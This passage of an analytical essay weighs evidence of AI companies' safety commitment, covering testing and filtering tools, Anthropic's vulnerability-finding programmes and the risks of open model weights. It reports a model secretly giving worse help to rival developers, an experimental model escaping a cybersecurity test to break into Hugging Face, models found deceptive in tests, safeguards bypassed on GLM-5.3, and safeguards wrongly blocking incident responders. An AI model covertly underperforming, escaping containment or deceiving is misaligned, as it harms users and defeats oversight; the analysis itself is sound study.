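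In the Stratechery essay, Thompson partly sympathizes with the cynics. He accepts that the model's abilities may well have justified a cautious launch, and he thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the dangers they describe. But he worries that their safety policies so reliably help the business too. When Fable launched, for example, Anthropic had it secretly give worse help to people developing competing frontier models. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It then had Fable openly pass such requests to a weaker model, but the policy still hindered its rivals.

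This is a good reason to give Anthropic less credit for such decisions, but not to assume bad faith. A sincere company and a cynical one could both have adopted the policy on competing models. Only caution that hurts a company's business distinguishes the two, and some delays don't hurt it. If a company postpones a product that wasn't ready, or that it didn't have enough chips to run, self-interest explains nearly all of the decision.

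CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may not count costs the same way governments do, and that not all signals are intentional. For example, a company might delay a model only because one engineer refused to approve it. If outsiders learned of such a delay, it could be better evidence of the company's motives than a carefully announced one.

### Working out how much to believe

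A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly an act should change someone's opinion of a company. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI companies are committed to safety. An observer who knows nothing else about a company should give it a 30% chance of being committed.

Now suppose that 40% of the committed companies publish their models' weights, compared with 50% of the others, perhaps because the committed companies sometimes hold back a model they think people could misuse. Suppose also that 50% of the committed companies have delayed a release because of worrying test results and then published those results, while only 10% of the others have.

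| What the company did | Committed companies (300) | Other companies (700) | Chance that a company that did this is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 120 | 350 | 120 ÷ 470, or about 26% |
| Delayed a release over published test results | 150 | 70 | 150 ÷ 220, or about 68% |

Publishing weights lowers the chance of commitment from 30% to about 26%, and the delay raises it to about 68%. The general rule is a version of Bayes' theorem. If *C* means that the company is committed and *A* is the act, then

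$$\frac{P(C\mid A)}{P(\text{not }C\mid A)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(A\mid C)}{P(A\mid \text{not }C)}$$

The odds start at 3 to 7. The last fraction is how often committed companies perform the act, divided by how often other companies do. For publishing weights, it is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, which changes the odds to 2.4 to 7. For the delay, it is 50% divided by 10%, or 5, which changes them to 15 to 7.

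How much a release reveals about a company's commitment to safety depends on how likely committed companies are to make it compared with others, not on its size. Suppose one company publishes a model that cost $5 million to train and another publishes one that cost $500 million. The second release may be far more useful to the public. But if committed companies are 0.8 times as likely as others to make either release, both should lower an observer's estimate of the probability that the company is committed by the same amount. A large release is better evidence of commitment than a small one only if companies that don't care about safety are especially unlikely to make it.

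People who believe that open weights protect the public will object to the assumption that committed companies publish less often. Swapping the two figures, so that 50% of committed companies publish and 40% of the others do, gives a company that publishes about a 35% chance of being committed, which is slightly above the starting point instead of slightly below it. Publication is weak evidence in both cases, because both kinds of company publish so often.

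The result for delays is much more sensitive to self-interest. If delaying becomes good publicity, more of the uncommitted companies will do it:

| Share of uncommitted companies that delay | Chance that a company that delays is committed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 30% |

In the last row, both kinds of company delay equally often, so an observer learns nothing from a delay. Thompson's criticism of Anthropic is, in effect, that the true figure is higher than the company's admirers assume.

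The example includes published test results because a company with a late product can easily blame safety if nobody can check. Delays blamed on safety would therefore be common among uncommitted companies too. These companies would be less likely to publish worrying test results, which are harder to fake and may frighten customers if real.

With the same invented numbers, a company that has never delayed a release has only a 19% chance of being committed to safety, but this calculation assumes that all companies had the same opportunities to delay. If a company's tests never found anything alarming, it had no reason to delay, and its record shouldn't count against it. Similar acts also shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. If a company postpones three versions of a model because of the same unsolved problem, the second and third postponements add less evidence than the first.

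Nobody has measured these percentages for real companies, and doing so would be hard because there are few companies and no list of which ones are truly committed. An observer has to estimate them from what each company stands to lose. Publishing Claude's weights would put Anthropic's main source of income at risk, while Meta could publish Llama and keep selling advertisements. A three-month delay would also cost a start-up that depends on model sales far more than it would cost Meta, so the same announcement from both should raise an observer's opinion of the start-up more.

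## How much do companies share that is made for safety?

Most of what AI companies publish, such as PyTorch and the Model Context Protocol, would be just as useful if every model were harmless. A smaller share is meant to reduce the harm models can do, including programs that test how a model behaves, models that screen other models' inputs and outputs, and research on keeping models under control.

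This section counts a release as safety-specific if its main purpose is to find, prevent or understand harmful behaviour. Some cases are borderline. Safety researchers can learn a lot from OLMo's training data, but it doesn't count because Ai2 publishes it for every kind of research. Muse Spark Open had extra safety training, but it doesn't count either because it is a general product. The section does include support for securing ordinary software, because AI has made flaws in that software much easier for attackers to find.

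### Tools for testing, filtering and inspecting models

Anthropic published Petri, a program for testing models' behaviour, in October 2025. A researcher writes an instruction describing a situation, such as the model finding signs of fraud while handling a company's accounts. An AI agent then plays the people in the situation, simulates the model's tools and keeps the conversation going for many turns. Petri then scores and summarises what the model did. Anthropic says a researcher can try out an idea this way with a few minutes of work.

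For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 leading models and found cases of deception and of helping people do harm. People still need to review the results. *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (Holguin, 2025) reports that some models flagged harmless actions as wrongdoing because the story seemed to call for it. Petri also draws partly on publicly funded work, since The Decoder reported that Anthropic built it on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

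Microsoft's PyRIT, first published in 2024, is a toolkit for testing the security of AI products. It imitates an attacker by sending a product many versions of a hostile request, scoring the answers and using the scores to choose what to try next. It does this far faster than security staff can by hand.

Content filters are separate models that check whether a user's request or the main model's answer breaks a rule. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, checks messages against a list of hazards such as violent crime. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy the developer has written and reasons about whether a message violates it. A video game forum can therefore allow talk of killing but forbid talk of cheating without training a new filter, although the reasoning takes extra time. Filters are especially useful to people who run open-weight models on their own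 machines, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave the filter out.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, first published in 2024, helps researchers study what happens inside Gemma models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Gemma Scope contains sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each list as a few active "features" out of many thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas. A researcher can see which features are active when the model gives a false answer, then turn one up or down to test whether it is the cause. University researchers could train autoencoders themselves, but most lack the computing power to cover every layer of a large model.

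### Money and access for open-source security

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had together given $12.5 million for the security of open-source software. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which specialise in such work, manage the money. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* also gives the joint figure, so anyone who adds up companies' announcements could easily count the same money several times.

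Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a larger programme. Anthropic gave eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from the public because of the model's hacking ability. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine.

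Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which used it to start a programme on responsible AI that will run for at least three years. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced an additional $35 million fund for open-source security, paid in Claude usage credits.

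Excluding Anthropic's part of the joint grant, cash makes up about 3% of the $139 million. Credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and recipients can spend them only on Anthropic's models. Some of the $100 million also covers large companies scanning their own products. Still, the early access was worth more than its price, because nobody else could buy it at the time.

Credits can't be used to pay maintainers, however, and open-source projects may most need money for people's time. It's FOSS's *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack* welcomes the donations but objects that they tend to go to established foundations while many small, equally important projects struggle.

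### From findings to fixes

Anthropic also uses Claude to search open-source software for security flaws, and publishes the results. When Claude flags a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Some reports go to the maintainers without this check. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without the outside check, and had released fixes for 629.

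The programme looks better or worse depending on which fixes are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, whether or not they replied.

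| Fixes | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" | All 37,966 possible flaws | 0.6% |
| 629 released by maintainers | All 37,966 possible flaws | 1.7% |
| 629 released by maintainers | The 5,087 reported flaws | 12% |

The last row is the fairest measure of what maintainers did with the reports, since they can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The 12% may still rise, because fixes take time. The 94.2% figure gives a much better impression, but it covers only the sixth of the findings that the firms checked, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic itself calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure.

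VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that the work succeeded, since the aim was to fix flaws before attackers used them. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may partly explain its sharp tone.

The shortage of people to check findings is a more serious problem. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. The service, OSS Scanner, skips this review and sends findings directly to volunteers' projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

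Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, describes an early test in which professional testers examined 97 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, who considered Anthropic's reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

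The maintainers of curl, which a huge number of programs use to transfer data, had a different experience when they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once on 5 November. Project lead Daniel Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were minor vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the reported flaw.

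Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The earlier test covered only findings rated high or critical, while Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low, so the two results don't conflict. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

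Other programmes send fewer reports and check them first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it reported. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, and the bugs in his 15 projects may be easier to fix. But if checking is the bottleneck, credits that produce more findings are less useful than credits or cash that help people deal with the ones they have.

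### Counting safety research

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of companies' safety research. It is a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it counts publications from 2023 to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
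| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 90% of the 127 publications. Anthropic produced the most, but without 2025, Google DeepMind would lead it by 31 to 26.

Zach Stein-Perlman started the collection for AI Lab Watch, his website about AI companies' safety practices, and covered work up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute added later work and the entries for Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Two compilers may judge borderline papers differently, so small differences between companies or years don't mean much. Stein-Perlman was also cautious about the numbers on his broader scorecard, writing in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he mostly saw it as a collection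 of information.

To be included, a publication must plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from models that pursue the wrong goals. Studies of models' internals and tests of dangerous abilities qualify. Research that mainly makes models more capable doesn't, and neither do papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The compilers also exclude model cards, which leaves out a lot of safety information. Anthropic's 244-page report on Mythos Preview wouldn't add to its total, though a short paper on a relevant topic would.

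Because only certain topics count, a company that works on privacy or on protecting children may do valuable research without scoring a point. Z.ai scores zero, yet the Future of Life Institute credits it elsewhere in the same index with some safety research built into its products. A zero means that the compilers found no qualifying publication, but the company may still have done some safety work.

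How much a company publishes also depends on its size. Suppose one company has 200 safety researchers who publish 40 papers, and another has 20 who publish 8. The first gives the public more research, but the second publishes twice as much per researcher, so it may be making a bigger effort for its size. Papers also differ greatly in value, and a team can often split one project into three papers.

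The counts for Chinese companies could be too low, because compilers who search mainly in English are more likely to miss reports in Chinese. But language can't explain the zero for xAI, which is American, and it probably doesn't explain the zero for Mistral, a French company that publishes for an international audience.

Some companies also pay for research that outsiders publish, which may not count toward the companies' own totals. The Future of Life Institute lists $7.5 million from OpenAI for a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI offer researchers free use of their models, typically up to about $1,000 each. This is enough for many small experiments but doesn't include access to a closed model's weights.

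### Better measures of a tool's value

Four measures give some indication of whether a published tool benefits anyone: whether outsiders use it, whether someone still maintains it a year later, whether it has produced findings that embarrassed its publisher, and whether the publisher uses it on its own models. A count of papers or tools can't show whether anyone benefits from them.

The history of Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing AI models, offers limited evidence about the company's commitment to safety. In January 2026, *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic. In May, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, as a third version came out. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

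| Measure | Petri | Anthropic's search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Use by outsiders | The UK AI Security Institute has used it in research | Maintainers have acknowledged 3,635 reports |
| Upkeep | Two new versions in seven months, then a new owner | Too recent to judge |
| Embarrassing findings | Few at launch, when Claude was among the best performers | A public record of how few findings have led to fixes |
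| Use by the publisher on its own models | Yes, on each new Claude model | Doesn't apply, since it scans other people's software |

Use by one demanding outsider is better evidence than many downloads, since many of those may be automatic. The UK AI Security Institute is such a user, because it employs specialists who could have chosen or built something else. Acknowledged reports are weaker evidence, because maintainers may feel obliged to answer unsolicited reports. Whether projects stay enrolled in OSS Scanner will be more informative, so Stenberg's doubts are more useful evidence than the number of sign-ups.

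Petri needs upkeep because models change and old scenarios may end up in their training data. For Gemma Scope, upkeep means releasing autoencoders for newer models. An existing autoencoder still works on the model it was made for, but it loses most of its value when researchers move on. Google DeepMind published a second set, for Gemma 3, in December 2025, and the best sign of upkeep now would be a set for Gemma 4.

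Handing over a tool can be a way of abandoning it, so it matters who works on it afterwards. Anthropic also had a good reason to hand over Petri, because it was writing a test that it used to grade itself and its competitors, and an independent owner is better placed to do that fairly.

The third measure is the hardest for a company to fake. Holguin reports that in the results Anthropic published when it launched Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 were more deceptive. The ranking may well have been accurate, but publishing it did Anthropic no harm. A company with well-behaved models will have fewer embarrassing results to publish, and it would be unfair to give it a lower score for publishing fewer.

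A better version of this measure is whether the company committed to publishing before it knew the results. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws partly meets this standard. For each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the ledger contains a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. If it withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn, which is how VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn findings.

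A company that uses a tool it published shows that it trusts the tool for its own decisions. But a company that tests its models with Petri may also be tempted to train them until they score well on it. A good score would then show that the model had learned the test, which is another reason for outsiders to write new scenarios.

### When safety work also helps the company

Some critics doubt that safety work should count in a company's favour, because it can also make models more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want. It later helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell to millions of people, which intensified the race between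 AI companies that many safety researchers had worried about.

Safety work can also bring customers and good publicity. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was mostly marketing. Participants who use up their free credits can pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to keep using Mythos Preview, so the programme may create customers as well as fix software.

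The work can still be useful to others. A maintainer who fixes a dangerous flaw protects the same users whether Anthropic reported it out of concern or for publicity. The objection about capabilities is stronger, because a method that speeds up the development of dangerous models could do more harm than good even if its inventors meant well. The Future of Life Institute tries to address this by excluding research that focuses on capabilities, but as the 2017 method shows, a paper can be hard to classify when it first comes out.

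As with other releases, self-interest matters more when judging the company's commitment to safety. Anthropic already has six firms checking Claude's findings. Hiring six more would be better evidence that it wants the flaws fixed than announcing another ten thousand possible flaws, because hiring would attract less notice.

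## Does publishing model weights make the public safer?

Few people object when a company publishes a testing tool such as Petri, but publishing model weights is more controversial because a capable model can help anyone who downloads it, including criminals. People on both sides want to protect the public, and both sides gained new evidence in 2026.

### Public goods and public bads

In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Economists use this term for something, such as the light from a lighthouse, that is both non-rival and non-excludable. Non-rival means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable means that nobody can practically stop others from using it.

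| | Easy to withhold | Hard to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Time on a company's AI servers | Fish in the open sea |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Unpublished weights | Published weights |

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without leaving less for others, and a licence restrains only those who obey it. Running the model, however, takes computer time that others then can't use. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the file takes up about 320 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Few people own hardware that can run a model that large, though anyone with money can rent it.

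Something can have both properties of a public good and still cause harm. Air pollution does, and economists call it a public bad. If a published model can help people break into computers, one attacker's use leaves it just as useful to the next, the developer can't take it away from either of them, and their victims can't opt out of the harm.

Economic theory predicts that companies will supply too few public goods, because they can't charge everyone who benefits, and too many public bads, because other people bear the harm. A company that publishes model weights gets only some of the benefit and bears little of the harm, so its choice to publish or withhold them is poor evidence of whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

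Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because they give their weights away, as the theory predicts. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet standards for performance and safety. Paying only for models that pass a safety standard would address both the funding problem and the safety problem, if the standard were good.

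### The case for publishing

Open weights let anyone test a model without asking its developer. In 2026 two government institutes, a security firm and a competitor all tested Z.ai's models and published the results. Some safety research also needs the weights themselves. Gemma Scope, for example, examines a model's internal workings.

People often compare publishing weights with open-source software, where more readers find more bugs, but repairs work differently for the two. Someone who finds a hole in OpenSSL can submit a fix, and users get it with their next update. If an open-weight model turns out to help with an attack, whoever discovers this can warn everybody, but an attacker has no reason to install a safer version. Weights also reveal less than source code does, and James Landay told Stanford HAI that publishing them is merely "open distribution". Inspection therefore probably improves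 the safety of later models more than that of the model already published.

Publishing weights also gives defenders a tool that no supplier can withdraw. For example, Hugging Face's staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a July 2026 break-in at the company. The attacker, an AI agent, had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agent then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

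Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried closed models, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked their requests. Staff then used GLM-5.2 to work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, when such work would usually take days. Running the model on the company's own machines also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

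Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so the episode supports its commercial interests, but the company drew a fairly modest conclusion. It said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have their own model ready before an attack. At the time, it didn't know which model the attacker had used. Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that it was an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test. An open model therefore helped to investigate damage done by a closed one. The case shows that a company can lose control of a model without publishing it, but one case can't show whether open or closed models are more dangerous.

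Governments can also cut off a closed model. Stanford HAI mentions a US Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. A bank that relied on either for security work would have had to replace it, while an open-weight model on the bank's own servers would have kept running.

When a company publishes a model's weights, attackers get the same tool as defenders and can keep it just as long. Developers of closed models can favour defenders, as Anthropic did when it gave Glasswing's partners early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI both let organisations register to use the models that are best at hacking, but a firm that hasn't registered may discover in the middle of an attack that it can't use them. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those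 who study defence.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on the field. In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for every user. In biology, by contrast, Amodei fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. The events at Hugging Face provide no evidence about that risk.

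Supporters also argue that open weights spread power. Landay points out that with closed models, a few firms decide who gets access, what they pay, and which values are built in. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a handful of companies. This is also a safety argument, because people may need protection from whoever controls AI as well as from criminals who use it.

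But publishing weights lets more people use a model without enabling them to make one. Training a frontier model still takes a huge data centre, and people who build on open weights depend on the developer for the next version, as Meta's users found when the company kept Muse Spark closed. Landay himself warns that if "open" only means "downloadable", the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag". Still, people who already had Llama could keep using it after Meta changed course, a protection Anthropic's customers don't have.

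### The case against publishing

Publishing a model's weights weakens its safeguards, because people can often train away the built-in ones and run the model without the others, such as screening of requests. If someone finds a way past a closed model's screening, the developer can improve it, but no developer can impose such improvements on other people's copies.

One reply is that the weights are only part of the danger. Foerster says much of it lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model open files, run code and act on its own. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, similarly says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. This is true, but it does little to support the case for open weights, because whoever downloads the weights also chooses the harness. A better reply is that a developer might keep dangerous abilities out of the weights,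 so that no safeguard would be needed to hide them. Amodei cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts as promising. If such methods work, the objection applies only to particular models, not to open weights in general.

Developers can't monitor what people do with a model they run on their own machines. A company that runs a closed model might notice a customer using it to probe hundreds of hospital networks and ban the account. If the same person did this with a downloaded model, the developer wouldn't know.

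The same privacy protects honest users, such as Hugging Face's investigators or a clinic summarising patients' notes. Many people also use large open-weight models through hosting firms, which could watch for abuse much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Such monitoring would catch careless offenders, but a serious criminal can rent hardware and run the model on it directly, or look for a host that doesn't check.

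The objection that a developer can't recall a release is harder to answer. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after launch, the owner of a closed model can disable it the same day, but people who downloaded an open model will still have it ten years later. Closed weights offer less protection if thieves can steal them, but the company can try to prevent theft.

Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting similar models elsewhere. This is a strong point about national policy, given how good the Chinese models are, but a weaker excuse for an individual company, because even the first developer to publish can say that somebody else would have done so anyway.

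Some dangers also fade with time. As people repair the software flaws that today's models can find, those models become less useful to attackers. A method for making a dangerous virus would stay dangerous much longer, because people can't fix the human body's weaknesses as easily as they fix software.

### How far do open-weight models trail at hacking?

If open-weight models reach an ability some months after closed ones, defenders have that long to prepare before it spreads. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated this gap for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with the closed models that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

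AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The second kind was a simulated company network in which the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack in the main simulation involved 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

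| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | As good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | As good as Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | As good as Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's main estimate of the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The last row shows that DeepSeek's model was further behind on the simulated network, so the estimate describes the best open-weight model better than a typical one. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of these tests and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned badly.

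The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February. Both agencies, using their own tests, put the leading open-weight model about four months behind in hacking. AISI had earlier used outside data to estimate a gap of four to eight months in general ability.

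The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. AISI also didn't try very hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. It tested only hacking, so its estimates in months are not a sound basis for predicting when an open-weight model might help make a biological weapon.

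The difference in cost makes the gap less reassuring. One full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts won't help if the model always fails at the same step, but the lower price makes it much cheaper for both attackers and defenders to search a large number of websites for an easy flaw.

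A head start is also useful only if people act on it. By early November, seven months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers had a released fix. Open-weight models had come close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability well before then.

### GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. An answer came in August with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had deliberately trained to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks,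 only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai tested.

Anthropic's own analysis, published on 29 September, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, but that defenders can benefit from the model too. The trade press reported the result as GLM-5.3 coming near Mythos Preview in exploit tests (Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). That puts the gap between the two models at about four months, the short end of AISI's range.

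Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had kept Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model dangerous, so it gains if readers decide that publishing a similar model was reckless. Outside tests support Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3's abilities, at least in part. Fasano and colleagues quote a CAISI assessment from 17 September that called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and never completed the other ten. This was the firm's best result so far for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

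The figures on safeguards have limited importance because, even if Z.ai's safeguards had resisted every technique in the tests, people with the weights could still have tried to train them away. Stronger safeguards would mainly have stopped unskilled users and those who use the model through a hosting service. That would have helped somewhat, since there may be many such users, but it wouldn't have made the weights safe to publish.

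Claude's safeguards held in Anthropic's tests, but safeguards of this kind also blocked Hugging Face's investigators. A filter that refuses every request containing attack code would get a perfect score against attackers but be useless to people responding to an attack. A fair comparison would report how often each model wrongly refuses defenders as well as how often it wrongly helps attackers.

### Marginal risk

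A dangerous ability in a published model doesn't by itself show that publishing the model made the world more dangerous. The harm might have happened anyway with other tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this point in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked researchers to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do:

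$$\text{marginal risk}=\text{expected harm with the release}-\text{expected harm without it}$$

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose a six-step method for assessing how much risk an open model adds. Researchers identify a specific threat, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model. Next they look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that the research wasn't good enough to establish how much risk open models added.

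GLM-5.3 is a good test case. One possible threat is a criminal gang that hacks hospitals for ransom but has nobody skilled enough to write its own attacks. Such gangs already buy stolen passwords and ready-made tools. They could also use Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July that CAISI found better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Existing defences include backups, software updates and AI scanning, though many hospitals install updates slowly.

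To estimate the added risk from GLM-5.3, researchers should compare it with Kimi K3. Comparing it with no AI would attribute to Z.ai harm that was already possible, and comparing it with Claude would mainly show what good safeguards can do. Software companies can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws before attackers do, but small hospitals still have to install the fixes. The largest uncertainty is how well success in a simulated network predicts success in real break-ins.

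Whether publishing model weights makes the public safer depends on who uses the model better. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that gangs would break into hospitals 200 times a year with the tools they already have.

| | Attackers gain more | Defenders gain more |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins without the release | 200 | 200 |
| Added by gangs using the model | +60 | +60 |
| Prevented by defenders using the model | −40 | −80 |
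| Break-ins with the release | 220 | 180 |
| Marginal risk | +20 | −20 |

Suppose gangs use an open-weight model to commit 60 extra break-ins at hospitals. If the model's release also prevents more than 60 break-ins, it makes hospitals safer overall. Newspapers could report the same attacks whether or not the release prevented others. Counting crimes that involved the model therefore can't show whether the release made hospitals safer, because the count leaves out prevented break-ins.

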